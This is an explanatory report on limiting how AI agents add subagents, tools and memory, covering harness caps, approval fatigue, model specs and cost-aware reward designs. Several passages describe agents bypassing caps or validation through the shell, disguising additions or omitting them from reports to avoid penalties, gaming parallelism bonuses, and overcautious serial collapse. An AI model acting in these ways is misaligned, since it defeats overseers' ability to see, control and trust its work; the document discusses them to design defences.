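An instruction written for one model may not suit another. For example, the sample delegation instruction for Opus 5 would discourage Fable 5 from delegating frequently, as Anthropic recommends it should. Anthropic advises developers to assume that any technique that names a model was measured only on that model, and to test it before using it with another. The simplest test is to run the new model with and without each old instruction and compare the needless and missed additions.

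### Numerical caps

A cap holds even when the model misreads or ignores its instructions. Anthropic recommends setting caps as well as instructions, because an instruction only steers the model. Claude Code has three for subagents:

| Cap | Default | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Depth | Three layers below the main agent | Subagents in the bottom layer do their work themselves |
| Concurrency | 20 subagents running at once | The harness refuses new subagents until some finish |
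| Spending | None | The harness refuses new subagents, stops those in the background and ends the run with an error |

The depth cap limits how far delegation can multiply. If every agent starts five subagents, three layers contain 5 + 25 + 125 = 155 subagents. A depth cap of one allows only the first five. The concurrency cap limits how fast an agent can spend money and how many subagents can interfere with each other at once. It wouldn't reduce the total of 155, since each subagent could start as another finished. Sessions that use a setting called ultracode are exempt from the concurrency cap.

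Only the spending cap limits the total cost, and developers have to switch it on. In Anthropic's example, a developer asks for an audit of every service in a code repository, with a depth of one, at most five subagents at a time and a limit of $5. The final cost can slightly exceed $5. If the run reaches the limit, it ends with an error, so the user may have paid for several finished searches that the main agent never combined.

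Other harnesses have different defaults. OpenClaw allows five layers, five active subagents per agent and eight running at once. Nous Research's *Subagent Delegation* gives the Hermes agent's default as ten at once, which users can raise without limit. SAIGE did best on everyday tasks with four agents, including the main one, and all of these limits are well above that. They are useful for stopping runaway delegation, but an agent can waste a great deal without reaching them.

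A cap also applies regardless of whether a subagent is useful. With a limit of five, the harness will allow five needless subagents and block a sixth that would have been worth adding. A developer can reduce this problem by finding the largest worthwhile team in past runs and setting the cap slightly above that size.

The agent also needs to know when it has reached a cap. Hermes returns an error when a batch of tasks exceeds the limit, so the agent knows to divide the batch. If the harness silently dropped the extra tasks, the agent might report the whole batch as complete. Claude Code can also limit the number of turns a subagent takes. When a subagent reaches the limit, Claude Code marks its output as partial, and the main agent can resume the subagent.

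A cap limits only the additions that the harness counts. Claude Code's concurrency cap counts subagents that the model starts with the dedicated tool, but it wouldn't count another coding agent started through a shell command. A developer who wants to ban subagents completely therefore needs a permission rule for the shell as well as one that blocks the subagent tool.

### Validation before registration

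A validation step checks that an addition meets a standard before the agent can use it. *OpenSage* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a toolkit that lets models create their own tools and subagents. When an agent writes a tool, it also writes a description, an interface and a list of the other software the tool needs. The toolkit checks these before registering the tool. It runs each set of tools in a separate container, so tools that need different versions of the same software don't interfere with each other.

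Checking a tool's details before registering it prevents incomplete registrations and makes tools easier to find later. The agent has to write those details, and the toolkit has to prepare containers, which it saves for reuse. But the check doesn't detect a perfectly described tool that returns wrong answers, or one that works correctly but never saves any effort.

OpenSage also lets an agent search its existing subagents by name or description before creating a new one. This can prevent duplicates only if the agent runs the search, and Li, Wang and colleagues found that leading models used the toolkit's features inconsistently and sometimes misused them. A harness could run the search itself and show the agent any close match before accepting a new tool or subagent.

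The harness could also require an expected number of uses, an expiry date and a few test cases. It could then reject a tool whose expected uses fall below its break-even count. An agent might inflate its estimate to pass the check, so the harness should compare past estimates with actual use.

An agent with a shell can bypass validation, just as it can bypass a cap, by writing a script and running it without registering it. That is acceptable for temporary scripts, which need little assurance, but the harness should check anything that will remain for later sessions.

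### Human approval

When additions require approval, a reviewer can block any of them, but only if they notice a reason to refuse. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably safe, so the rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless.

In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, researchers replaced one permission prompt partway through a coding session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users, but the decline suggests that people review each request less carefully when requests are frequent.

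Anthropic used these results to support its automatic alternative, a classifier that blocked 89% of the same commands. The classifier checks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. A needless script or subagent is usually none of these, so the classifier can replace some human checks for danger but doesn't measure whether an addition is worthwhile.

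#### What approval adds to the cost

These figures help to estimate oversight cost. Suppose a person's time costs $60 an hour and each prompt takes ten seconds, or about $0.17. For the script in the earlier example, which saves $0.12 a use and breaks even after 20 uses, the timing of approval makes a large difference:

| Extra approval | Added cost | Break-even count |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 20 |
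| One minute when the agent saves the script | $1.00 once | 29 |
| Ten seconds before every run | $0.17 a use | Never |

Approving every run beforehand takes more effort than the script saves, so the script would not be worth building however often it was reused. If safety requires the approval, the agent should include that effort when deciding whether to build the script.

Whether approvals are worth their cost also depends on how often people catch dangerous commands. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous. Reviewing 1,000 prompts takes 2.8 hours and costs $167. If people catch 13.6% of dangerous commands, each catch costs about $1,200. If they catch 5%, each costs about $3,300. Either cost could be reasonable for preventing a $5,000 loss, but not a $50 one. People may catch needless additions even less often, because an unnecessary script looks less alarming than a command that deletes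 data.

Users also avoid frequent prompts by writing rules that let some shell commands run without asking. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written such a rule. Anthropic found that many of these rules allowed any Python or Node.js command, so an agent could write a new tool in either language and run it without approval. Automatic mode does not apply such broad rules. A sandbox is another alternative. It restricts what commands can reach, but Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* notes that each new capability needs its own configuration. For an agent that often makes tools, this adds to the assurance work.

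People seem to consider larger decisions more carefully. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented and 3% of individual permission requests. Some rejections may reflect a change of mind or personal taste, so these rates don't measure how many errors people caught. Still, users are likely to pay more attention if an agent asks them once about a plan that lists the proposed subagents, their budget and any files to keep than if it asks about each one separately.

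### Garg's four rules and a rejected approval step

In *The Orchestrator's Tax* (2026), Rahul Garg, a software engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, describes how he turned a troublesome session into standing instructions. He was using Claude Code to restructure part of a program. The orchestrator had started four subagents at once, and their results were arriving out of order. Garg found the session harder to follow than the code, stopped work and asked the orchestrator to assess its decision to delegate.

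Three of the subagents had taken about 12, 5.5 and 7 minutes, and the fourth was still running. Working in parallel had thus cut the time for the three finished jobs from about 25 minutes to 12. But the review turned up three problems:

- The orchestrator had suggested checking on the subagents, and Garg agreed. The tool it used copied a subagent's full transcript, tens of thousands of tokens long, into the main context. The same thing happened at a second check.
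- Two subagents were working on the same area of the program. Each had to learn the same design and testing conventions before it could begin.
- One subagent temporarily set aside all uncommitted changes in the shared repository while others were writing to it. Nothing broke, but it could have disrupted their work.

According to the orchestrator, the transcripts used more tokens than the repeated learning. Garg cautions that this ranking is the orchestrator's own account of its mistake, because there was no record of the tokens each call used. The transcripts and timings were real, but it is unknown which problem used the most tokens.

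Garg was more concerned that the transcripts stayed in the main context, where they competed with useful information at every later step. The direct cost of keeping them can be modest. At Anthropic's prices for Fable 5.1, a 30,000-token transcript kept for 50 steps would cost about $0.30 to read the first time and $0.38 in total to resend over those steps. Any harm to the orchestrator's decisions could cost far more, but Garg didn't measure that.

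Garg then added four rules to the project's instruction file, keeping them short because every session loads them:

1. Prefer two to four subagents at a time. Before starting five or more, consider merging tasks that share files or conventions.
2. Don't check on a running subagent if the answer is already known, and don't fetch a full transcript to answer a simple question.
3. Don't let subagents run commands that affect the whole repository while others are working.
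4. If two tasks involve the same files, treat that as a reason to merge them.

The limit of four wouldn't have changed the original session, which had four subagents. The rule about shared files might have changed it by giving the two related tasks to one subagent. A harness could enforce some of the rules more reliably than an instruction can, for example by blocking repository-wide commands for subagents or returning a short status instead of a transcript. Hermes delivers results to the main agent automatically, and Nous Research advises that the agent end its turn instead of reading transcripts while it waits.

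In a later session, Garg loaded coding and design skills and assumed that subagents would follow them too, but subagents don't inherit skills from the main session. Garg's first idea was to have the orchestrator list the subagents it planned to start and the skills each would load, then wait for approval.

Garg rejected this because there was no evidence that bad plans were getting through for lack of approval. The orchestrator had been missing a fact about how skills work. Approval would also have delayed every similar session without keeping the transcripts out of the main context, and Garg expected to start confirming the requests automatically, much as Anthropic's testers did.

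The orchestrator now names the skills that each subagent needs and points it to the right files. It asks for confirmation only when it plans to use five or more subagents or when it is unclear which subagent is responsible for a file. To test a new rule, Garg asks whether a competent orchestrator would choose correctly if it were given one missing fact. If so, the instruction should state that fact and leave out the procedure.

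This is one engineer's experience, with no measured comparison before and after the rules. Garg set the thresholds while using Claude Sonnet 5, hasn't tested them with other models and presents the file as a sample to adapt.

### Developers' published rules

OpenAI and Anthropic also publish documents on how they want their models to behave across many harnesses. The 27 October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* barred models from accumulating computing power, data, credentials or other resources as a goal in itself. A model could consider accumulating them only as a means of following its instructions.

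The same version prohibited the model from acquiring resources, starting subagents or modifying itself unless applicable instructions explicitly authorised it. Those instructions could come from a developer as well as a user, and the rule didn't require separate approval for every subagent. A developer could have met the requirement by switching on a multi-agent service and telling the model when to use it.

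Once authorised, the model had to stay within an agreed scope, which could include permitted tools, a maximum cost and a time limit. Subagents had to follow the same scope and respect later changes, including an order to stop. If the work needed more than the scope allowed, the model had to ask. OpenAI also warned against making the scope so narrow that users get used to confirming everything, the problem Anthropic later measured.

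The passage on self-modification doesn't specify whether saving a note or script counts. A developer can remove the doubt by listing the kinds of additions the agent may make. OpenAI acknowledged that its models didn't yet fully follow the document, so a harness still needed its own limits.

OpenAI has since updated the Model Spec. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on 29 October 2026, describes a version organised around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and minimising harm. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared this version with the old one and judged them similar in philosophy and practice. That is a general judgement, so a developer who relies on the October 2025 wording about subagents should check it against the current text.

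Anthropic puts more weight on judgement. *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) attributes most foreseeable unsafe behaviour to harmful values, limited knowledge or a lack of wisdom, and aims to give Claude the qualities it needs to act well. The company's summary, *Claude's new constitution*, requires Claude to be "broadly safe", which means not undermining appropriate human mechanisms for overseeing AI.

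Under that requirement, an agent shouldn't write a script to approve its own commands or start a subagent outside the harness's logs, even if doing so would save a lot of work. An unnecessary subagent that people can see and stop doesn't undermine oversight in the same way, so preventing that kind of waste still depends on the developer's instructions and caps.

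## Training models to weigh the costs

Instructions and caps restrain a model's existing habits. Training can change those habits, provided that using resources lowers the model's training score. Most published methods of this kind train a model to decide how to use subagents, because nearly all of a subagent's measurable resource use occurs within a single task.

### How a cost enters the reward

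In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and training makes the choices in high-scoring attempts more likely. The score is the reward. The simplest reward that includes cost is:

reward = success − λ × cost

Success is 1 if the attempt solves the task and 0 if it doesn't. λ (lambda) sets how much each unit of cost counts against success. At λ = 0.1, ten units of cost cancel out one solved task.

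Many recent methods use group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. The model attempts the same task several times, and each attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average. Training makes the text of above-average attempts more likely and the text of below-average attempts less likely. Because each attempt is compared only with others at the same task, the model's choices aren't penalised just because the task is hard.

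In this invented example, a model makes four attempts at a task. It delegates in two, which both succeed at a cost of 5 each. It works directly in the other two, which cost 1 each, and only one succeeds. The average reward is 1 − 5λ for delegating and 0.5 − λ for working directly, so delegating earns more when λ is below 0.125 and working directly earns more when λ is above it. Delegating adds half a success per attempt on average for four extra units of cost, so it is worthwhile only if a success is worth more than eight units.

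| Attempt | Reward at λ = 0.05 | Advantage | Reward at λ = 0.15 | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delegates, succeeds | 0.75 | +0.15 | 0.25 | −0.05 |
| Delegates, succeeds | 0.75 | +0.15 | 0.25 | −0.05 |
| Works directly, succeeds | 0.95 | +0.35 | 0.85 | +0.55 |
| Works directly, fails | −0.05 | −0.65 | −0.15 | −0.45 |

The successful direct attempt has the largest advantage under both delegation penalties. But under the lower penalty, the failed direct attempt outweighs it, and the two average −0.15. Under the higher penalty they average +0.05, so training moves the model away from delegating even though delegating never failed.

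Small groups also make the result depend on luck. If direct work succeeds half the time, both direct attempts will succeed in a quarter of groups. In those groups, working directly looks better however small the penalty on the alternative. Training needs many groups for these chance results to average out.

This reward has two other weaknesses. When every attempt in a group fails, only the costs differ, so training reinforces the failed attempt with the lowest cost. The reward can also favor giving up when λ is large. In the example, an attempt that gave up immediately at no cost would get a reward of 0, which is higher than the reward for either strategy once λ is above 0.5.

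The other weakness comes from a common extra step in GRPO, which divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose the stated penalty per unit of cost is λ, and all four attempts at a task succeed, two at a cost of 5 and two at a cost of 1. Before the division, the advantages are −2λ and +2λ. After it, they are −1 and +1 for any positive λ. The size of the penalty then has no effect on tasks that the model always solves, and even a tiny penalty pushes the model strongly towards the lower-cost attempts.

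### Charging only for correct answers

Cui, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Uno-Orchestra*, avoid rewarding cheap failures by applying the cost only when the answer is right. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, as an orchestrator. At each turn it either answers directly or divides the task into subtasks. For each subtask it picks one of nine commercial models and a type of action, such as searching the web or running code. Its reward is:

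R = b × [(1 − α) + α × (1 − ĉ)] + (1 − b) × S

Here b is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and ĉ is the cost on a scale from 0 to 1. S is a bonus of at most 0.1 for a well-formed plan, and α is 0.1. A correct answer therefore scores between 0.9 and 1, depending on its cost. A wrong one scores at most 0.1, so a low cost can't make it score higher than a correct one.

The same limit makes the cost penalty weak. Suppose that in the invented example delegating is at the top of the cost scale and working directly is at the bottom. Delegating earns 0.9, while working directly earns at most 0.55 on average, so the reward would favour delegating no matter how many dollars the top of the scale represented. The scale also changes during training, because it is calculated from the square roots of the costs of the last 1,000 attempts. The model is therefore penalised for spending more than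 it recently did, and the penalty for a given dollar amount changes.

The model first learned to imitate 61,201 records of successful work by stronger orchestrators. It then trained by reinforcement learning on 2,976 harder questions, making eight attempts at each. Cui and colleagues discarded tasks that the untrained model could already solve, which were the least likely to need a subagent. In 15.6% of the imitation records, the orchestrator answers directly, and these are the clearest examples of leaving subagents out.

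Cui and colleagues compared the result with 22 other methods on 13 benchmarks, including maths, coding, long documents and tool use. The other methods included routers, which pick one model per question, and systems that run a whole team. The strongest team system, AgentOrchestra, averaged about 66% at $1.21 a question. The table shows Uno-Orchestra's results after each stage of training:

| Stage | Average score | Cost per question |
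|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.1% | $0.18 |
| Imitation | 61.3% | $0.17 |
| GRPO | 74.5% | $0.16 |
| GRPO with branching attempts | 76.0% | $0.17 |
| Full method, with separate credit for each turn | 77.0% | $0.10 |

Cost fell by 41% at the last stage, when training began to score individual turns. If an attempt succeeds, a single score for the whole attempt rewards a needless subagent along with the useful ones. Scoring each turn lets training discourage just the call that created the needless subagent.

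These stages don't show how much the cost term contributes, because every reinforcement stage included it. Another comparison suggests that the term is not enough by itself to keep costs down. During training, the orchestrator received only anonymous labels for the nine models, reshuffled for each attempt. When Cui and colleagues gave the GRPO version the real names, its accuracy rose by less than one point in each subject, but its cost rose from $0.16 to $0.82 a question. The orchestrator apparently chose famous, expensive models more often, despite a cost penalty of at most 0.1.

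### Scoring cost separately

Another solution keeps success and cost separate until the last step. *E3-ORCH* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) trained an orchestrator that sets one intermediate goal, or milestone, at a time. For each milestone, it writes a plan that lists the subtasks, their dependencies and the subagent assigned to each. Independent subtasks run in parallel, and the orchestrator receives the results before setting the next milestone.

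To find out which decision made a difference, the training returns to a point in an earlier attempt, keeps everything before it, and has the model choose again. The new branches share a history, so a difference in their results comes from the new choice and what followed it. Each milestone or plan then has three rewards:

- **Performance** is based on how many of the attempts that continue from the decision succeed. It allows for small samples by giving the probability that the decision is better than one with no successes in the same number of attempts. One success in one attempt earns 0.83, and four in four earn 0.996. A plain success rate would give both a score of 1.
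- **Cost** is the average cost of the alternative branches minus the cost of this one, divided by their standard deviation. If two branches cost 5 and 1, they earn −1 and +1.
- **Completeness** is 1 if the plan is well formed and runs, and 0 otherwise.

The training converts each reward into a separate advantage, then adds the advantages with weights of 1, 0.1 and 0.1. This prevents the problem described above because the weights apply after the division. Even on a task that every attempt solves, the cost advantage counts for only a tenth of its normalised size.

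The cost reward has a similar limitation. Branches with costs of 100 and 101 also earn +1 and −1, so the reward doesn't distinguish a large saving from a trivial one. It also counts only the tokens that subagents write, not the text they read or anything the orchestrator writes, so long briefings and elaborate plans add nothing to the measured cost.

Liu and colleagues tested E3-Orch on seven benchmarks of maths, simulated household tasks, online shopping and research. They compared it with single agents, debating agents and other trained orchestrators. All the systems with an orchestrator used the same model for it. E3-Orch had the highest score on every benchmark, by 0.7 to 3.8 points, and its score per token was 1.16 to 1.59 times that of the best alternative.

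They also retrained it without the cost reward, and with the three rewards added together before the conversion into an advantage. The table gives the score, then the thousands of price-weighted tokens per task:

| Version | Maths | Household and shopping | Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 52.3, 6.2 | 66.5, 3.3 | 14.2, 10.4 |
| No cost reward | 50.6, 11.3 | 65.1, 5.7 | 13.5, 12.9 |
| Rewards added first | 50.5, 7.2 | 64.5, 3.5 | 12.9, 10.9 |

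Removing the cost reward raised token use by 24% to 82% and slightly lowered scores. A developer who looked only at the scores would barely have noticed the change. This result is the clearest evidence in these studies that a cost reward works.

The trained orchestrator could choose between a weaker subagent and a stronger one at twice the price. Over the course of training, the weaker one's share of the calls rose from 59% to 75% on a maths benchmark but fell from 55% to 32% on the household tasks, so the orchestrator didn't simply learn to pick the cheaper option. The two subagents ran the same model with different limits on how much text it could handle, and Liu and colleagues set the prices themselves.

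### Charging for the shape of the team

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *COLLATOR*, add a charge for the team's structure. Their orchestrator designs the whole team before any work begins. It writes a duty for each agent, chooses a small, medium or large model to run it, and lists which earlier agents' results it will receive. For a valid design, the reward is:

R = task success + 1.5 × token bonus − 0.1 × structural cost

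An invalid design gets a negative reward. The token bonus is 1 if the team's token use is at or below a lower limit for the task, then falls steadily as use rises, reaching 0 at an upper limit and staying there. Tokens count for half as much in a small model and twice as much in a large one. Unlike E3-Orch, COLLATOR counts the text that agents read as well as the text they write.

A team that gets the answer wrong keeps only a fraction of the bonus. If a correct answer earns 1 and that fraction is above two-thirds, a wrong answer that uses few resources can earn more than a correct one that uses many. Uno-Orchestra's reward is designed so that this cannot happen.

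The structural cost is a weighted sum of the number of agents, the number of links between them and the length of the longest chain. Chen and colleagues include it because more links mean that agents pass more text to each other.

The training also tests single choices. After a team has run, it deletes one link, replaces one duty with a generic one, or moves one agent to a smaller model, then runs the changed team and compares the rewards. It uses the difference to adjust only the words that specified that choice. This comes close to testing whether a particular addition was worthwhile.

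Testing single choices reduced token use by 10% to 32% on three benchmarks and raised accuracy by about one point. It also increased the number of tokens recorded during training from 7.33 million to 8.90 million. At those savings, the orchestrator would have to complete about 1,600 to 4,100 tasks to make up for the extra 1.57 million tokens. A company handling thousands of similar questions a day would get there quickly, but a small team might not get there before the model was out of date.

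Across six benchmarks of maths, general knowledge and coding, COLLATOR averaged 90.7%. The best fixed team averaged 88.5%, and a single agent that answers several times and takes the most common answer averaged 86.8%. The questions are short and a single agent usually gets them right, so a team could add little.

Chen and colleagues halved and doubled each cost weight. The table gives accuracy and tokens per question on general knowledge (MMLU), school maths (GSM8K) and algebra (AQuA):

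| Setting | MMLU | GSM8K | AQuA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard weights | 84.3%, 2,148 | 94.3%, 3,362 | 86.2%, 2,056 |
| Half the token weight | 85.0%, 3,212 | 94.7%, 4,801 | 86.2%, 2,964 |
| Double the token weight | 72.2%, 1,645 | 86.2%, 2,455 | 77.6%, 1,444 |
| Half the structural weight | 84.3%, 2,256 | 93.9%, 3,585 | 85.8%, 2,210 |
| Double the structural weight | 80.3%, 1,894 | 92.6%, 3,204 | 83.5%, 1,903 |

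Raising the token weight from half its standard value to the standard value cut token use by about 30% with almost no loss of accuracy. Doubling it from there cut token use by another 23% to 30%, but accuracy fell by 8 to 12 points. The useful range is narrow, and a developer can find where it ends only by training at several weights. Chen and colleagues never set either weight to zero, so their results don't show how training with the structural penalty compares with training without it.

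### Rewriting the prompt instead

A developer can also teach a model to weigh costs by editing its instructions rather than the model itself. In *AORCHESTRA*, Ruan, Xu and colleagues (2026) do this for an orchestrator, and state their aim as success minus λ times cost, the same formula as in the invented example. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reads six records of the orchestrator's work, along with its success rate and spending, and proposes a better strategy. After each of five rounds, the version with the best balance of performance and cost becomes the starting point for the next.

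On GAIA, a benchmark of 165 research questions, accuracy rose from 72.1% to 75.2% and the average cost fell from $0.70 to $0.57 a task. The accuracy gain is five questions and could be chance, but the 18.5% saving is less likely to be.

Ruan and colleagues also trained a small orchestrator, Qwen3-8B, to imitate 2,000 records of a stronger model's work, without penalizing it for cost. Its accuracy rose from 57.0% to 68.5%, while its cost rose from $0.36 to $0.68. The trained model made 56% more attempts to delegate. Each extra solved question cost about $2.78, which may be a good price, but the training did not test whether it was.

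People can read edited instructions and change a line when prices change. A price learned through reinforcement is spread through the model's weights, so changing it means training again. But a model can misread or ignore instructions.

AOrchestra's orchestrator can only delegate or finish, and E3-Orch's is also built to delegate all the work. Both learn which subagents to use and how many. Of these systems, only Uno-Orchestra's orchestrator can do the task itself, so its training comes closest to addressing whether to start a subagent at all.

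### Rewards that encourage parallel work

Penalizing a model for cost makes sense if it would otherwise delegate too much. Moonshot AI had the opposite problem when it trained its Kimi K2.5 model to run many subagents at once. According to the company's 2026 technical report, orchestrators tend to fall back on working alone, which the company calls serial collapse. The reward therefore includes a bonus for starting subagents.

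That bonus creates an incentive to start subagents that do nothing useful, which the report calls spurious parallelism. Moonshot countered this with a second bonus for subtasks that subagents complete. Both bonuses shrink to zero during training, so by the end only the quality of the result is rewarded. But a completed subtask wasn't necessarily needed, so an orchestrator could still hand out easy, pointless subtasks and collect both bonuses until they faded.

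Moonshot also limits the number of critical steps, which are the orchestrator's own steps plus those of the slowest subagent in each round. This measures waiting time, so ten subagents that run in parallel for 20 steps each count the same as one that runs for 20, although they use ten times as many tokens. Training with this limit should make a model faster, but it does little to reduce token use.

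### Tools and memory

Researchers trained models to ration ready-made tools before they could train them to ration subagents. *SMART*, the 2025 study that defined the tool-overuse rate, also used imitation to teach models when a tool is necessary. Each step in its training examples either relies on the model's own knowledge or calls a tool, and explains the choice. The trained models used tools 24% less and performed more than 37% better, although the training didn't penalize tool calls. Imitation made AOrchestra's small model spend more but made these models use fewer tools, so the examples matter more than the method.

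Training an agent to judge when to write its own tool is harder, because most of the tool's benefit may come in later tasks. *SEARL* (2026) trains a model together with a graph of the tools it has built, so that it can reuse them in similar tasks. A full calculation would include both the benefit of reuse and the effort spent on tools that are never reused.

AgeMem does something similar for memory. It gives the model separate actions to store, update, delete, summarise and retrieve information, and trains it to choose among them with a form of GRPO. The reward combines the result of the task with scores for how well the model manages its context and its stored notes. It gives credit for updating and deleting entries instead of penalising the need to do so, so an agent that saves a careless note and corrects it later can earn credit that an agent with a sound note doesn't.

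### Which costs the rewards include

| Method | Model use | Team structure | Assurance | Maintenance | Human time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues | Price of the calls, if the answer is right | No | No | No | No |
| Liu and colleagues | Tokens that subagents write | No | No | No | No |
| Chen and colleagues | Tokens that agents read and write | Agents, links and depth | No | No | No |
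| Ruan and colleagues | Dollars, shown to the model that edits the prompt | No | No | No | No |

None of the four penalizes the orchestrator for work that its choices leave to others, such as assurance, maintenance or human oversight. If a team includes an agent that checks the others, its tokens count like any others, so the penalty covers some checking within the task. The rewards for valid plans depend only on whether a plan runs.

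COLLATOR's structural cost could partly measure how hard a team is to oversee. A person who wants to know why a team gave a certain answer has to follow each agent and link, and a mistake can start in more places in a long chain. Suppose two teams use the same number of tokens, but one has two agents, one link and a chain of two, while the other has six agents, nine links and a chain of four. If every item had a weight of 1, their structural costs would be 5 and 19, whereas a reward based only on tokens would treat the teams as equal.

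The number of agents is a poor measure of risk. Six agents that only read files need less supervision than one that can delete a database. The team's structure also disappears when the task ends, so the penalty doesn't reflect maintenance. Chen and colleagues chose its weights to balance accuracy against token use. To make the penalty reflect oversight, a developer could time people as they trace errors through teams with different structures, then set the weights to match those times.

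### A proposal for training on the missing costs

The design proposed below has not yet been tested in an experiment. It would keep the methods above but change what the model trains on and what it is penalized for.

#### Sequences of tasks in which tools break

A reward for one task can't value a persistent addition properly. The script priced earlier costs $0.40 to build and saves $0.14 a use after running costs. It also has $2.00 of review and upkeep, and failures that cost $0.02 a use. The table shows what different kinds of training would teach about it:

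| What the reward covers | Net reward for building | Lesson |
|---|---|---|
| One task, building and running costs only | −$0.26 | Don't build |
| Ten tasks, building and running costs only | +$1.00 | Build |
| Ten tasks, all costs | −$1.20 | Don't build |
| Thirty tasks, all costs | +$1.20 | Build |

An agent trained on single tasks would learn never to save anything, and one trained on sequences that leave out some of the costs of saving would learn to save too much. The model therefore needs to train on sequences of different lengths, some that repeat a job many times and some that repeat it only a few, with a reward for the whole sequence that includes those costs.

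Partway through a sequence, the environment should change. A website might move a button, or a project might adopt a new test command. Training would then penalize the agent for the tokens it uses to repair a tool, and for wrong answers if it doesn't notice the change. The changes should come at random times, so that the model learns how often things break rather than when they break.

Training could find the value of one addition by branching, as E3-Orch does. Two branches start from the same point in a sequence, one that saves the tool and one that doesn't, and both continue to the end with the same changes. Training could also delete one saved tool and rerun the later tasks, much as COLLATOR deletes one link.

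This would take a lot of compute, since eight attempts at a 30-task sequence require 240 task runs for one group. COLLATOR saves some work by reusing the output of any agent whose inputs haven't changed. The same method would help here because many later tasks never use the tool.

It may seem unfair to penalise an agent for a change it couldn't have foreseen. *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses a similar problem by training an orchestrator only on the obstacles it caused. When a subagent pauses to report an obstacle, a model judges whether the orchestrator's earlier decision caused it. The orchestrator is at fault if it gave a vague assignment, but not if the user changed the request partway through. Small orchestrators trained this way succeeded 10% more often, in relative terms, than those trained with other methods.

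Excusing every unforeseeable change would be a mistake when scoring maintenance, because somebody has to repair the tool whether or not anyone could have predicted the break. Averaging over many sequences works better because it penalizes each kind of tool according to how often it typically breaks.

#### Charges for review time

Nobody can review every tool that a model writes during training, so the charge would have to be an estimate. A developer could time reviewers on a few hundred additions and fit a formula that predicts review time from features such as length, permissions and the number of files touched. At $60 an hour, a tool predicted to take ten minutes to review would cost the agent $10.

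The agent would then have reasons to write short tools, ask for few permissions and reuse tools that somebody has already approved. If the agent included tests that shortened the real review, the formula should reflect that too. The same approach would work for supervision, with a penalty each time the agent interrupts a person for approval.

The hard permission rules described earlier should stay outside the reward. If breaking them had a price, a large enough benefit could outweigh it.

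#### Stated prices that vary

A model trained with a single penalty, λ, learns to apply it to every user. In the invented example, the right choice changes at λ = 0.125, so a model trained at 0.05 would delegate for everyone, including users whose true penalty is 0.15. Developers should instead state the penalties in each training sequence and calculate the reward from them. For example, one project guide might count a code review as five minutes and another as an hour.

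The model could then earn a high reward only by reading the prices and responding to them. A developer could later change its behaviour by correcting a number in the project guide. About half of the sequences should have prices at which an addition is worthwhile, so that the model doesn't learn to do less whenever cost is mentioned.

### Where the proposal could fail

#### Wrong prices

The estimates of review and upkeep will often be wrong. An error does no harm unless it changes the model's choice, and then the size of the loss can depend on the direction of the error. In the invented example, a model that assumes a price of 0.05 when the true price is 0.15 delegates and loses 0.10 a task. A model that assumes 0.15 when the true price is 0.05 works directly and loses 0.30 a task. Overestimating is three times as harmful here, so a developer can't be safe just by rounding estimates up.

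Explicit numbers make these errors easier to correct, but the developer still has to find the errors by comparing predicted review times with real ones, especially after training. A model trained to lower its predicted review time may learn to write code that takes people longer to read than the formula predicts. The developer could check for this by timing reviews of a fresh sample of the model's tools, then refit the formula.

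#### Hidden additions

Penalizing additions gives the model an incentive to disguise them. It could copy code inline or start agents through the shell, as described earlier, or put a helper inside the user's project. Under COLLATOR's structural penalty, it could merge four duties into one agent with a very long brief, which would make the team look simpler without making it easier to check.

As in testing, the penalty for additions should be based on the harness's logs and whatever the agent leaves behind. The agent's own report should never increase the penalty. Otherwise, training would reward the agent for omitting additions from its summary, which is worse than the waste the penalty is meant to prevent. An agent that discloses what it saved shortens the review and should receive a smaller penalty.

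A helper inside the user's project may be a legitimate part of the work or a disguised addition to the agent, and telling which can take human judgement. Some disguised additions will be missed in the logs and go unpenalized, so a fall in recorded additions during training is not enough to show that the model has become more selective.

#### Excessive caution

COLLATOR shows that a higher cost penalty can suddenly make the work worse, and Kimi K2.5's serial collapse shows that a model may settle on working alone even without one. Adding penalties for review and upkeep would increase that danger.

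Group training can make such caution permanent. Suppose a model saves a tool in only 2% of attempts. In a group of eight attempts, there is an 85% chance that none of them saves one. The group then contains no evidence that a tool would have helped, so training on it can't correct the habit. The remedy is to force the addition in some branches and use the reward to judge whether it helped. This resembles Moonshot's temporary bonus for starting subagents, except that a useless addition earns no bonus.

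Uno-Orchestra's limit on the cost penalty also helps keep the model from becoming too cautious, but a limit would be wrong for the missing costs. Adding a tool that saves one task and then needs a week of repairs should be able to earn a strongly negative reward. It would be better to leave the penalties for these costs uncapped and stop training when the model starts to miss more useful additions.

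#### Poor transfer to new kinds of cost

A model may learn to respond only to the kinds of prices it saw in training. The results from E3-Orch are somewhat encouraging. After training, Liu and colleagues added a third subagent that was more capable and more expensive. Without retraining, the orchestrator scored higher on all seven benchmarks than it had with two subagents, and it used 12% to 37% fewer tokens than the cheapest alternative method. It had learned to read a list of subagents with their prices and abilities. However, the new price was of the same kind as the prices in training and appeared in the same place in the prompt.

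A model's response to a charge for a reviewer's time or a tool's upkeep might not transfer so easily from training to real projects. In *AllocBench*, Claude Haiku 4.5 responded to a stated price in a game with coloured balls but hardly at all when writing code, although the price worked the same way in both tasks. A model trained on invented prices in short simulated projects could similarly ignore a sentence stating an equivalent price in a real project guide.

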